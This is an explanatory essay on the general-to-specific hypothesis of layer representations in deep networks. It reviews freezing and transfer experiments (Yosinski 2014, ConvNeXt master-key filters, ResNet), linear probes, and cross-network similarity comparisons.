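# Do shallow layers learn universal representations and deep layers task-specific ones?

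## The claim and how it can be tested

A deep neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, transforms it and passes the result to the next, until the last layer produces an answer, such as the name of the object in a photograph or a guess at the next word of a sentence. Training adjusts the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that govern these transformations, until the network gives the right answers. Nobody specifies what the layers in between should compute, so researchers have to find out after training what each one does.

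Many people believe that a network's first layers learn features that help with almost any task, while its last layers learn features that help only with the task it was trained on. This is called the general-to-specific pattern. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, call it "generally accepted" and cite eight papers for it, although they also examine evidence against it. Teaching material presents it as fact. According to *transfer learning*, an official tutorial for the widely used programming library TensorFlow, a network's earliest layers learn "very simple and generic features" that carry over to nearly any kind of picture. The chapter on reusing networks in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) is based on the same idea.

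Research papers also repeat the claim, though their methods don't always follow it. *Image-Based Techniques and Ensemble Soft Voting for Malware Classification* (2026) cites the claim as its reason for using networks trained on photographs to sort images of malicious software. It then takes its features from the second-to-last layer, where the claim implies that results will be poor.

### From input to output, layer by layer

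A convolutional network, the standard design for images through the 2010s, takes a grid of pixels as input. Its first layer has a set of filters, each a small square of weights, often three by three. The network places a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel by the corresponding weight and adds up the products, then moves the filter along and repeats. A filter with −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right detects vertical edges. Its sum is zero on a patch of even grey, where the products cancel, and large on a patch that is dark on the left and bright on the right. The grid of sums over the whole image, called a feature map, shows where the edges are. The network uses the same filter at every position, as *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) explains, so the layer can find an edge anywhere in the image.

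The second layer runs its own filters over the feature maps of the first and can respond to combinations of edges. Between layers, the network applies a nonlinear step, such as setting negative sums to zero. Without this step, the stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear layer. Pooling steps shrink the maps by summarising small regions. In the TensorFlow tutorial, the network MobileNetV2 turns a picture of 160 by 160 pixels, with three colour values each, into a grid of 5 by 5 positions with 1,280 values each. Averaging over the 25 positions leaves one list of 1,280 numbers, from which the final layer computes the network's output.

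A transformer, the design behind today's language models, first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, a vector, for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stack in terms of a residual stream: a running sum, one for each token, that every block reads from and adds to. Within a block, the attention layer moves information between tokens, so that the vector for "bank" can come to reflect a "river" three words earlier. A second layer then works on each token alone. After block $\ell$ the stream is

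$$x_\ell = x_0 + b_1 + b_2 + \dots + b_\ell,$$

where $x_0$ is the token's first vector and $b_i$ is what block $i$ added. An output layer converts the final sum into a score for every possible next token. Vision transformers do the same with images, using square patches in place of words and often an extra "CLS" token that gathers information about the whole picture.

The running sum matters for the general-to-specific pattern because a late layer in a transformer may still hold much of what the early layers wrote. Information stays in the stream unless a later block removes it, whereas in a plain convolutional network each layer's output replaces the one before, so whatever a layer drops is lost. *Talking Heads* traces an example in GPT-2, an early language model, in which some layers write a feature into a small part of the stream and later layers read it.

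A layer's representation of an input is the list of numbers the layer produces for that input. A feature is a property that the representation tracks, such as an edge at a certain angle, a dog's ear, or the past tense. One number may track one property, but *Can machine learning for quantum-gas experiments be explainable?* (2026) notes that in convolutional networks the evidence for a concept is usually spread over many filters and layers. Some networks have eight layers and others more than a hundred, so comparisons between them use relative depth, which is a layer's position as a percentage of the network's total depth.

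Few people train a large network from scratch for each new task. They start from one already trained on a broad task, its pretraining objective, such as sorting a million photographs into a thousand classes or predicting the next word of a text. The usual recipe, described in Keras' *Transfer learning & fine-tuning*, is to freeze the pretrained layers so that their weights no longer change, add new layers on top and train only those. An optional last step, fine-tuning, unfreezes some or all of the old layers and continues training on the new data at a low learning rate. People commonly use the general-to-specific pattern to decide which layers to keep frozen. The TensorFlow tutorial keeps the first 100 of MobileNetV2's 154 layers frozen and fine-tunes the rest.

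### Simple, recurrent, transferable

People who call early layers "universal" can mean several things, each of which needs different evidence. One is that early features are simple, which researchers can check by looking at them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Zeiler and Fergus visualised the filters of AlexNet, a 2012 convolutional network, and saw edges in the early layers and increasingly complex patterns in deeper ones.

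Another claim, recurrence, is that the same feature or representation appears in networks trained separately. Theorists often mean this by "universality." *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) uses the term for a collection of findings that representations resemble each other across random starting weights, architectures and training tasks, and even between vision and language models.

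Transferability is how useful a layer's representation is, without retraining, for a task the network wasn't trained on. Only transferability could justify freezing the early layers and building on them.

A feature can be simple and recur across training runs but still be useless for another task, as an invented example shows. Suppose a packing plant trains a small network to separate ripe tomatoes from green ones, and its first layer learns a single filter that subtracts each pixel's green value from its red value. If the plant trains the network ten times from different random weights, this simple filter appears every time, because the task requires only colour. But if the layer is copied into a network that has to find fractures in X-ray images, it outputs only zeros, because the red and green values are equal at every pixel of a grey image. Training the later layers cannot recover the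 fracture.

Real networks show milder versions of this. *FaCT* (2025) found the concept "red surface" in a late layer of an image classifier, alongside "baby faces" and "shoreline", so simple features are not confined to the early layers. In *IRIS*, Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026) measured how well vision transformers encode the angle of a striped pattern at each depth, then tested six of the networks, frozen, on nine visual tasks. MAE, which was trained to fill in hidden parts of images, encoded angles strongly up to the last layer, yet did almost as badly as the worst network, AIMv2, which lost this encoding within the first tenth of its depth. The DINO networks did best; they kept the encoding until about 60 per cent of their depth, after which it faded. Six networks are few, and they differ in more than this one feature, but if simple features made a representation transferable,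 MAE should have done well.

### Two reasons to expect the pattern, and what they leave open

*How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014), the study that later papers cite most often for this pattern, gives one reason why shallow layers would be general and another why deep layers would be task-specific. The first reason is that every photograph contains edges and patches of colour, so a first layer that detects them is useful whatever the later layers do. Networks trained on photographs do tend to learn first layers of this kind, made up of colour blobs and Gabor filters, which respond to stripes of a particular angle and width. This happens whether the networks are trained to name objects or trained without labels. It is so common that, according to Yosinski and colleagues, researchers who get any other result suspect a bug.

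A recent experiment supports this reason. *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (2026) trained the early layers of a convolutional network on images without labels, froze them and trained only the remaining layers to classify objects. Accuracy stayed high with up to half of the layers frozen, but dropped sharply when the frozen layers had random weights. Early layers can therefore learn features useful for classification from images alone, though the experiment does not show whether early layers trained with labels are equally independent of the task.

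The labels make the output layer task-specific. A network that sorts pictures into $N$ classes ends in $N$ output units, and each unit has to respond to its own class. A unit for "jackfruit", for example, is of no direct use for classifying medical scans.

Yosinski and colleagues infer from these two end points that a transition from general to specific must happen somewhere in between. This follows, but the end points don't determine the shape of the transition. Transferability could fall a little at every layer, hold steady until the output layer and drop only there, or rise to a peak in the middle. Even the second-to-last layer need not be specific. It has to arrange the classes so that the output layer can separate them, but it may also keep any amount of other information. The TensorFlow tutorial relies on this. It discards MobileNetV2's output layer, freezes everything else and trains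 about 1,200 new weights to tell cats from dogs, which gives roughly 97 per cent accuracy on held-out pictures. This is an easy test because MobileNetV2 was trained on ImageNet, a photograph collection with many classes of cats and dogs.

An older argument suggests that deeper layers could be the more widely useful ones. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, expected deeper layers to yield representations that are "more abstract – and ultimately more useful". They reasoned that abstract concepts build on less abstract ones and that different tasks draw on overlapping sets of underlying factors. On that view, a wheel detector deep in a network might help with more tasks than an edge detector does directly.

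Both reasons are also weaker outside the convolutional networks that inspired them. Vision transformers can combine information from the whole image in their first block, as Mohan and colleagues point out, so their design doesn't force them to learn small local features first. Text has no obvious counterpart to an edge. And predicting the next word draws on grammar, facts and style, so a layer could be entirely specific to that objective and still be useful for many other tasks.

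### Frozen transfer, linear probes and similarity scores

The most direct test of transferability is frozen transfer, in which the experimenter trains a network on task A, copies its first few layers into a new network, freezes them and trains the remaining layers from random weights on task B. If the new network performs as well as one trained entirely on B, the copied layers have kept what B requires. If it performs worse, the copied layers may be specific to A, or the cut may have separated neighbouring layers that had adjusted to each other. Yosinski and colleagues (2014) therefore ran the same procedure with A and B identical as a control. They define a layer as general with respect to a particular B, and the test is easier to pass when B resembles A. It is also easier for early layers to pass, since the new layers above them can learn most of what B requires. Each data point in the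 2014 study took nine and a half days on a graphics processor.

A linear probe is much cheaper. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, leave the network as it is, take the representation $h_k$ of layer $k$ and train a linear classifier on it:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_k + b).$$

The softmax turns scores into class probabilities, and only $W$ and $b$ change when the probe is trained. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers that measure temperature in many places at once. In ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, the probe's error on the 1,000 ImageNet classes fell at nearly every step, from 94 per cent after the first of 16 blocks to 31 per cent after the last. Those probes used the network's own training labels, so they show its progress towards the task it was trained on. To measure transferability, researchers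 train the probe on labels from a different task. Harun and colleagues describe this use as widespread.

A probe measures how accessible information is. The amount of information about the input cannot grow with depth. If a later layer $Z$ depends on the input $X$ only through an earlier layer $Y$, then $I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$, where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. If universality meant the amount of information, raw pixels would be the most universal representation. The 94 per cent error early in ResNet-50 means that a linear classifier usually cannot identify the object from the features there, although the later layers evidently can. Frozen transfer and probes can therefore give different results for the same layer. For example, a layer of edge detectors may transfer frozen without loss of performance, while a probe trained on its output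 performs poorly.

Probe scores also need a baseline. In Alain and Bengio's small network for handwritten digits, untrained layers with random weights cut the probe's error from 8 per cent to 2. Probes can also memorise their training labels. Hewitt and Liang, whose method Belinkov reviews in *Probing Classifiers* (2021), correct for this by training the probe a second time on random labels, which it can only memorise, and subtracting that accuracy from the first. The difference tends to be large for linear probes and small for more complex ones, which is an argument for keeping probes linear. But a linear probe misses whatever the layer stores in nonlinear form, and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) stresses that a low score does not show that the information is absent.

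A probe's high accuracy does not show that the network uses the information the probe finds. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, fine-tuned a 12-layer vision transformer to count shapes, then copied the vectors of single patches from the network's run on one image into its run on another. In the middle layers, copying one shape's vector from a two-shape image into a one-shape image changed the network's answer from 1 to 2, although probes could read the count from such vectors only poorly. In the final layers, probes read the count from these vectors with more than 90 per cent accuracy, but copying them did not change the answer.

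That result comes from one model on artificial images, but the same gap appears in language models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that in Qwen3 14B a probe could often identify a word's category, but the directions it used only weakly affected the model's predictions. Someone who wants to reuse a layer can mostly ignore this gap, since the information is there to read, but it matters a great deal for any claim about what late layers are for.

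Testing whether representations recur across networks requires a different tool, a similarity score. Researchers run the same inputs through two networks and compare which inputs each layer represents as similar. If a layer in one network places a lynx near a leopard and far from a teapot, they check whether a layer in the other does the same. Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, summarizes this comparison as a number from 0 to 1. Researchers cannot compare the layers number by number, because the seventh number in one layer has no particular relation to the seventh in another. Elhage and colleagues note that one could even rotate a transformer's whole residual stream, together with the weights that read and write it, without changing the model's behavior.

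A high score is evidence only of recurrence; two of the tomato networks would score close to 1. A high score may also reflect the inputs more than the learning. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) found that untrained versions of 79 architectures also share some structure, though it differs strongly from the structure trained networks share. This is a particular concern for early layers, which have altered the image least and where the pattern predicts high scores anyway. A stricter check is to join the first part of one network to the last part of another through a simple conversion. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) lists several studies in which networks trained for the same task could be joined this way with little loss of accuracy.

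## The layer-transfer experiment of 2014 and its repetition on newer networks

By 2012, researchers knew that the first layers of most image networks look alike, with the same stripe filters and colour blobs. *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?* (2022) later confirmed that ImageNet networks with different architectures learn highly consistent first layers, which are very unlike their initial random filters.

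Higher layers were harder to inspect. Researchers can view a first-layer filter's weights as a small picture because the filter applies directly to pixels. A layer-4 filter applies to the feature maps of layer 3, so its weights are unreadable when displayed this way.

### Pictures of the later layers

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, found a way to visualize these layers too. They trained an eight-layer network, closely modelled on AlexNet, on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. To see what one feature map in layer 4 responds to, they ran a photograph through the network, kept the activation they were studying, set all others in that layer to zero and ran the network backwards. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small region, so they recorded where these values came from on the way up and returned values to those positions on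 the way down. They then set negative values to zero and applied the layer's own filters, flipped. Repeating these steps down to the pixels gave an image resembling a fragment of the original photograph, in which the parts that had caused the activation stood out. They did this for the nine validation photographs that activated each feature map most strongly.

Layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours, and layer 3 to textures such as mesh or printed text. Layer 4 was more class-specific, responding to dog faces and birds' legs. Layer 5 responded to whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in many poses. The reconstructions showed that one map in layer 5 responded to the grass in the background of its nine photographs, which otherwise seemed to have little in common. The lower layers also converged within a few passes through the training data, while the upper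 ones needed 40 to 50.

Zeiler and Fergus checked the pictures by covering parts of a photograph with a grey square. When the square hid the region that a picture highlighted, the activity in the feature map dropped sharply. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) found that the method used to produce the pictures does not always work well in networks without max pooling, and that it produced no sharp, recognisable images for the higher layers of such a network. The method also relies on a person to look at nine pictures and decide that they show, for example, "dog faces". *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) calls this subjectivity a major limitation, since the people who interpret the pictures are usually those who developed the method.

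The pictures cannot show whether a layer is useful for another task. Zeiler and Fergus tested this separately and got a result that the class-specific pictures would not suggest. They first removed from the ImageNet training data the few images that also appear in Caltech-101 and Caltech-256, two other collections of object photographs. They then kept the first layers of their trained network, put a linear classifier on top and trained only the classifier on the Caltech collections.

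| Layers kept | Accuracy on Caltech-101 (%) | Accuracy on Caltech-256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.8 | 24.6 |
| 1–2 | 66.2 | 39.6 |
| 1–3 | 72.3 | 46.0 |
| 1–4 | 76.6 | 51.3 |
| 1–5 | 86.2 | 65.6 |
| 1–7 | 85.5 | 71.7 |

A full network trained from scratch on Caltech-101 reached only 46.5 per cent. The layers that looked most tied to ImageNet's classes were therefore the most useful for recognising new classes. However, this is a linear-probe result, and the Caltech photographs resemble ImageNet's. On PASCAL, whose images show whole scenes with several objects, features from the same network scored 3.2 points below the best existing method.

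### Copy, freeze, retrain

Yosinski and colleagues knew of these results and took them as a sign that even late layers are fairly general. But the earlier studies had only shown that copied layers beat a network trained from scratch on the new task, often with little data. Yosinski and colleagues set a stricter standard. They gave the new task enough images to train a good network of its own, then asked at which layer the copies began to fall behind that network. They proceeded as follows:

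1. Divide the 1,000 ImageNet classes at random into two sets of 500, A and B, with about 645,000 images each.
2. Train an eight-layer network of the AlexNet type on each set. These are the base networks.
3. Run frozen transfer from A to B with the first *n* layers. If *n* is 3, layers 1 to 3 come from A, and layers 4 to 8 learn from B.
4. Repeat this for every *n* from 1 to 7 and in the other direction, from B to A.

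The experiment used four random divisions of the classes. It did not test *n* = 8, because a network with all eight layers frozen would learn nothing about B.

The base networks classified 62.5 per cent of the validation images correctly. Layers 1 and 2 transferred almost perfectly. Freezing three layers reduced accuracy slightly, and freezing four or more reduced it further, with a loss of about 8 percentage points when seven were frozen.

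Yosinski and colleagues also ran a control in which they froze the first *n* layers of base network B and trained new layers above them on task B again. Accuracy still fell, even though the frozen layers had been trained on this task and so could not be too specific for it. The loss was absent at layers 1 and 2, greatest at layers 4 and 5, and almost gone at layers 6 and 7. Without this control, they would have concluded that features become specific from about layer 3 onwards.

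Their explanation is fragile co-adaptation, meaning that neurons in neighbouring layers adjust to each other when all layers train together. When layer 4 is frozen and layer 5 restarts from random weights, training does not find an equally good match. The problem disappears near the output, because one or two layers are easy enough to relearn.

The control makes it possible to split a loss into two parts. If $a_B$ is the accuracy of the base network, $a_{BnB}$ that of the control and $a_{AnB}$ that of the transfer network, then

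$$a_B - a_{AnB} = (a_B - a_{BnB}) + (a_{BnB} - a_{AnB}).$$

The first bracket is the loss from broken co-adaptation and the second is the loss from specificity. In an invented example, a base network scores 60 per cent. With four layers frozen, the control scores 54 and the transfer network 51, so the total loss is 9 points, of which 6 come from broken co-adaptation and 3 from specificity. With seven layers frozen, the control scores 59.5 and the transfer network 52, so the total loss is 8 points, of which 7.5 come from specificity. Without the control, layer 4 would look slightly more specific than layer 7. The subtraction assumes that the cut reduces accuracy as much for layers from A as for layers from B, which the experiment does not test.

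In the 2014 experiment, broken co-adaptation caused most of the loss at layers 3 to 5, and specificity was the main cause only at layers 6 and 7. Specificity was also a matter of degree. With seven frozen layers that had never been trained on any of the 500 target classes, the network lost 8 points but still reached about 54 per cent accuracy, compared with 0.2 per cent for guessing.

### More distant tasks, random weights and fine-tuning

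A random division makes the two tasks similar. ImageNet has 13 classes from the cat family, so each half gets six or seven of them. To make the tasks less similar, Yosinski and colleagues separated 551 classes of man-made things from 449 classes of natural things. They used an existing hierarchy of categories for most classes and assigned the remaining 68 by hand, putting pizza in the man-made set and strawberries and volcanoes in the natural one. With this division, the loss in accuracy grew faster with depth and reached 25 points at the last transferable layer, compared with 8 for the random division.

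These networks were compared only with the base networks, so the 25-point loss can't be divided exactly between the effect of the cut at layer 7 and the effect of specificity. But the same cut caused almost no loss in the earlier control, which suggests that most of the loss came from specificity. How specific a layer looks therefore depends heavily on the second task, since the same seven layers would look fairly general in one experiment and quite specific in the other.

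Features from the distant task still worked much better than random ones. When Yosinski and colleagues froze layers with random weights, accuracy dropped quickly over the first two layers and was close to chance from the third. They caution that this is one data point and that other settings might suit random weights better. *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?* tested VGG networks, another plain convolutional design, with the first layer frozen instead of trained. In the deeper versions, this made almost no difference to accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. This weakens the evidence from success at layer 1, because if later layers can compensate for an untrained first layer, they can probably also compensate for one with slightly wrong features.

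Yosinski and colleagues also let the copied layers continue to learn on the new task. The losses in accuracy disappeared, and the networks were on average 1.6 points better than networks trained only on the new task, or 2.1 points better if they had started with at least five copied layers. Longer training does not explain the gain, because control networks that trained just as long on their own task did not improve similarly. The late layers were therefore too specific to use frozen without losing accuracy, but they were still a better starting point than random weights.

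People have drawn two different rules of thumb from this study. One is that late layers are task-specific and should be replaced. The other is that transferring more layers is better. *Deep transfer learning for image classification* (2022), a survey, reports that the second rule has heavily influenced how people set up transfer learning, but also describes exceptions. On some datasets, Inception v4, a later convolutional network, did better when several layers or whole blocks were reset to random weights than when everything except the classifier was transferred.

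*Rethinking the Use of Vision Transformers for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025) cites the 2014 study as background on what the layers of vision transformers do, although the 2014 study's evidence comes from a single convolutional design with eight layers.

### Where the transition falls in other networks

Later researchers repeated the freezing test with other networks and tasks. In *On the Transferability of Representations in Neural Networks Between Datasets and Tasks*, Fayek, Cavedon and Wu (2018) made one change by copying every layer except the output layer, freezing the first few and continuing to train the others from their copied weights. Those later layers therefore started with weights already adjusted to the frozen layers, which should reduce the co-adaptation problem, though the researchers did not run a self-transfer control to check.

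Fayek and colleagues trained networks to recognise either speech sounds or the speaker's emotion, and moved layers between the two tasks. In two quite different architectures, early layers transferred best and transferability fell gradually with depth, as expected. With images, the direction of transfer mattered. Layers trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, which contain photographs of animals, vehicles and other objects, transferred fairly well to SVHN, a collection of house numbers, but layers trained on SVHN transferred worse to the CIFAR sets. A smaller training set cannot be the reason, since SVHN had about 598,000 training images and the CIFAR sets 45,000 each. Fayek and colleagues' explanation is that telling ten digits apart requires a narrower set of features than telling animals from vehicles.

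In *Optimal transfer protocol by incremental layer defrosting*, Gerace, Doimo and colleagues (2023) looked for the best number of early layers to transfer. They built artificial versions of CIFAR-10 that kept the ten classes but imitated the images with varying accuracy. The crudest version matched only the averages of the real images, the next also matched how pixel values vary together, and the most accurate came from an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and restores them. They trained a network on each version, kept its first layers and retrained the rest on 384 real CIFAR-10 images per class.

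With the crudest version as the source, it was best to copy no layers at all. Even the first layers had adapted to images with the wrong statistics, and copying them did harm. With better imitations, it was best to copy more layers. This counts against the idea that early layers are universal. The labels were the same in every version, so the early layers were specific to the kind of image and not to the classes. In *Rethinking Two Consensuses of Transferability in Deep Learning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) suspect that early layers are sensitive to the kind of image too. They measured transferability by how far fine-tuning moved the weights, and found that the lowest layer of ResNet-50 was not the most transferable on any of twelve datasets.

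Gerace and colleagues also found that the best cut between frozen and retrained layers moved towards the input as the new task got more training images. Retraining many layers on few images leads to overfitting, so freezing more of them works better, even if they fit the task imperfectly. As the number of images grows, the network can learn better layers than the ones it was given. When they moved a ResNet-18 from ImageNet to medical images of breast cancer, using the best cut with 5,000 images per class worked about as well as the usual practice of freezing nearly every layer with ten times as many images.

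The best place to cut a trained network therefore depends partly on the second task and on how much data that task has, so no fixed number of "general" layers can be right for every use.

### The man-made and natural classes again, ten years later

The most direct challenge to the 2014 study came from Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2024), in *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*. They repeated the test with man-made and natural classes on newer networks and concluded that deep filters are general. Their main evidence comes from ConvNeXt, a 2022 convolutional design that competes with transformers. They trained a ConvNeXt on the man-made classes, moved the filters from its first *n* layers into a new network, froze them and trained the rest on the natural classes. Accuracy was 86.9 per cent both without transfer and with the filters of all layers transferred, and it did not drop at any depth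 in between.

To test the result further, the researchers shuffled the transferred filters at random across layers, so that a filter from layer 2 could end up in layer 17. Accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. Repeating the filters of the first three layers throughout the network did not lower accuracy.

They also trained a small ConvNeXt on each of six datasets and exchanged filters between the networks, using networks that got their own filters back as a baseline. Photographs of food and pets have little in common, but a network for recognising pets did 9.5 points better with frozen filters from the food network than with its own, and 11.5 points better with filters from a network trained on hand-drawn sketches. The food network lost 9.1 points with filters from the pet network. The food and sketch datasets are large, while the pet dataset has fewer than 4,000 training images. Throughout the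 comparison, filters from larger datasets helped and filters from smaller ones hurt. No pair of datasets lost more than 0.1 points in both directions, as they should if filters specialised in their own subject. Small datasets seem to produce badly trained filters, and large ones filters that work anywhere.

Even the architecture mattered little. A ConvNeXt classifying pets reached 55.5 per cent accuracy with filters from HorNet, a differently built network trained on food images, and 52.4 per cent with the filters it had learned from pets itself.

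### What the frozen filters leave out

These results hold for one part of each layer. In an ordinary convolutional layer, every output map has a separate filter for every input map. With $C$ maps coming in, $C$ going out and filters of $k$ by $k$ weights, this takes $k^2C^2$ weights. ConvNeXt uses depthwise separable convolutions, which divide the work into two steps. The depthwise step gives each input map a single filter of its own and does not combine maps, which takes $k^2C$ weights. The pointwise step then computes each output map as a weighted sum of all the filtered maps at the same position, which takes another $C^2$ weights:

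$$Y_i = \sum_{j=1}^{C} W_{ij}\,(K_j * X_j).$$

Here $X_j$ is input map $j$, $K_j$ is its spatial filter, the star stands for sliding the filter over the map, and $W_{ij}$ are the channel-mixing weights. Babaiee and colleagues froze the $K_j$ and retrained the $W_{ij}$.

Most of the network's weights are in the part they retrained. ConvNeXt V2 Tiny has 6,624 spatial filters of 7 by 7 weights, or about 325,000 weights. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari, 2025) describes the layout of the 18 blocks that contain these filters. Each block also has two channel-mixing steps, which hold more than six million weights across all the blocks. The frozen filters therefore hold less than a twentieth of the network's weights.

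The mixing weights also determine what a filter responds to. Suppose a filter in layer 15 detects vertical edges. In the network for man-made things, it may receive a map that marks shiny metal, and so detect the side of a kettle. In the network for natural things, retrained mixing weights may supply it with a map that marks fur, and so it detects the flank of a cat. The same filter can therefore detect different features in the two networks. Yosinski and colleagues transferred whole layers, including all the weights that combine maps, so their experiment tested features, while the ConvNeXt experiment tested only filters.

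An earlier study shows how much retrained mixing weights can make up for. Gavrikov and Keuper (2023), in *The Power of Linear Combinations*, trained networks whose spatial filters kept their random starting values throughout. On ImageNet, six such networks, including ResNet-50 and two MobileNets, which use depthwise separable convolutions, lost only 3 to 8 points compared with normal training. ResNet-18 lost 35. The difference is that ResNet-18 has no channel-mixing step after its spatial filters. Where there is one, and several filters run over the same input, a weighted sum of their outputs equals the output of a single filter that is the weighted sum of them all:

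$$\sum_j w_j\,(K_j * X) = \Big(\sum_j w_j K_j\Big) * X.$$

With enough random filters, training can combine them into almost any filter by choosing the weights $w_j$. The equation does not hold exactly for depthwise layers, where each filter has its own input map, but the MobileNets also performed well.

If untrained filters come within a few points of trained ones, a successful transfer of trained filters is weak evidence about what deep layers have learned. It is still some evidence, because ConvNeXt lost no accuracy. Gavrikov and Keuper also found that the advantage of trained filters over random ones grows with filter size, and ConvNeXt's filters are 7 by 7 instead of the usual 3 by 3. The transferred filters are therefore probably better than random ones, but they still carry little information about the task.

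Two follow-ups from 2025 show this more clearly. In *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025) investigated how many different filters a ConvNeXt needs. They collected the filters of many trained networks, compressed each to a single number with an autoencoder and generated 50 representative filters from the range of those numbers. They then repeatedly removed the filter that accuracy depended on least and, with some refinement, arrived at eight. Four of the eight compute differences between neighbouring positions, two detect broader horizontal and vertical changes, one sharpens and one blurs slightly.

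In the largest ConvNeXt V2, they replaced each of 49,632 trained filters with the closest scaled and shifted copy of one of these eight. Without retraining, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 86.3 to 82.8 per cent, while using eight random filters instead reduced it to 0.09 per cent. They also trained ConvNeXt V2 Tiny from scratch with only the eight filters, kept frozen, and it reached 82.7 per cent, slightly above the 82.5 of normal training. On a small dataset of flowers, a small ConvNeXt with the eight filters reached 77.7 per cent, against 66.0 with ordinary training and 73.2 with filters transferred from ImageNet.

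Lindeberg and colleagues replaced the eight filters with textbook formulas for blurring an image and measuring how its brightness changes. Accuracy on ImageNet was almost as high as with learned filters.

Networks trained separately, on different data and with different architectures, arrive at nearly the same few spatial filters at every depth, which is strong evidence for recurrence. The filters are also simple, even in the last layers. But if a formula written without reference to any dataset can replace them, they contain almost no information about kettles or cats. Any task-specific information in a deep layer of ConvNeXt must then be in the mixing weights, which the transfer experiment replaced with new ones.

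In their 2024 paper, Babaiee and colleagues tested the mixing weights by transferring and freezing them, then retraining everything else. Accuracy fell even when the weights were returned to their own task, from 87.6 to 63.6 per cent on the food dataset and from 66.6 to 47.7 on sketches. As in the 2014 control, specificity can't explain such a loss, and Babaiee and colleagues suggest co-adaptation as the likely cause. Because the loss in the control is so large, the experiment can't show whether the mixing weights are general or specific.

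### Whole layers from a ResNet

None of this applies to the same paper's second experiment, in which Babaiee and colleagues repeated the test on ResNet-50 and copied and froze entire convolutional layers, including channel mixing. With all 49 convolutional layers frozen after being copied from the network trained on man-made classes, and only the output layer trained on natural classes, ResNet-50 kept 92.5 per cent of its original accuracy. Whatever the original accuracy was, the loss is at most 7.5 percentage points, compared with 25 for the 2014 network.

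The ResNet experiments had no self-transfer control, but that matters little at this depth, because a network given back all its own layers would only have to relearn its output layer and should lose almost no performance. The drop in performance after transfer is therefore probably almost all due to the layers being specific to their original task. Late layers in ResNet-50 are somewhat specific to their task, but much less so than the 2014 result would suggest.

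ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 kept much less of their accuracy than ResNet-50, close to the level of the 2014 network, while ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 kept about as much as ResNet-50 or more. ResNets have shortcut connections that carry each block's input past the block and add it to the output, which could preserve general information. Babaiee and colleagues conclude that these connections cannot fully explain the larger networks' results, because the smaller ResNets have them too. They also conclude that specialisation is not an inherent property of deep convolutional networks, because the deeper and more accurate networks here showed less of it, not more.

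The second conclusion is reasonable, but depth may not be the cause. The split between good and bad transfer falls between ResNet-34 and ResNet-50, where the design also changes. The three larger networks use blocks with channel-mixing steps and describe each image with 2,048 numbers before the output layer, compared with 512 in the two smaller ones. With 2,048 numbers, a linear classifier has more features to use, whatever the network's depth. Separating the two explanations would require varying the width of the last layer while keeping the depth fixed.

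Babaiee and colleagues also reversed the order of freezing in ResNet-18. They froze the last layers and trained the earlier ones on the new classes, then extended the frozen part step by step towards the input. In this direction, the early layers looked specific and the late ones general. The researchers present this as a paradox for anyone who infers specialisation from the 2014 curve. This is a fair warning about freezing experiments in general, because freezing more layers from either end leaves fewer free to learn, which alone can lower accuracy.

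The reversed experiment doesn't undo the 2014 result, because Yosinski and colleagues controlled for the number of free layers. Their self-transfer networks had just as few free layers and lost almost no accuracy with seven layers frozen, so a shortage of free layers cannot explain the loss in the transfer networks. The reversed experiment is also a different test, because free early layers can adapt their output to suit the frozen layers that follow, whereas frozen early layers cannot recover information they have discarded.

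The ResNet-50 result shares a limit with the test it repeats. Man-made and natural classes are as far apart as ImageNet allows, but both halves are photographs from the same collection. A picture labelled "lawn mower" usually shows grass as well, and Zeiler and Fergus had already found a late feature map that responded to grass behind other objects. A network trained only on man-made classes has therefore still been trained on many images that contain natural things. The result doesn't show how well the network's late layers would work on X-rays or drawings, which may also depend on details of the first training task, such as the number of classes and the resolution of the images.

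## Comparing the layers of separately trained networks, 2015 to 2026

Researchers compare the layers of two separately trained networks after training to test whether both learned the same layer. Freezing experiments don't show this.

Only comparisons between networks trained on different tasks or datasets can show whether late layers depend on the task, and the first studies mostly compared networks trained on the same task. If two networks learn the same task from different random weights, any difference between their late layers comes from the training run. If those layers match closely, both could still be specific to the task.

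### From single neurons to whole layers

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues began by comparing single neurons across several AlexNet-type networks, each trained on ImageNet from different random weights. They recorded how strongly each neuron responded to a large set of images, correlated every neuron in one network with every neuron in another, and paired the neurons one to one to maximize the total correlation.

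Some neurons had a close match in the other network and some had none. Sometimes a small group of neurons in one network represented the same features as a small group in the other, although no single neuron matched. For example, one network might have one neuron for red against green and one for blue against yellow, while the other network has two neurons that each respond to a different mixture of these contrasts. To account for this, Li and colleagues tried to predict each neuron from a weighted sum of neurons in the other network. This worked well for the first two layers and poorly for layers 3 to 5, and they said they did not fully understand why.

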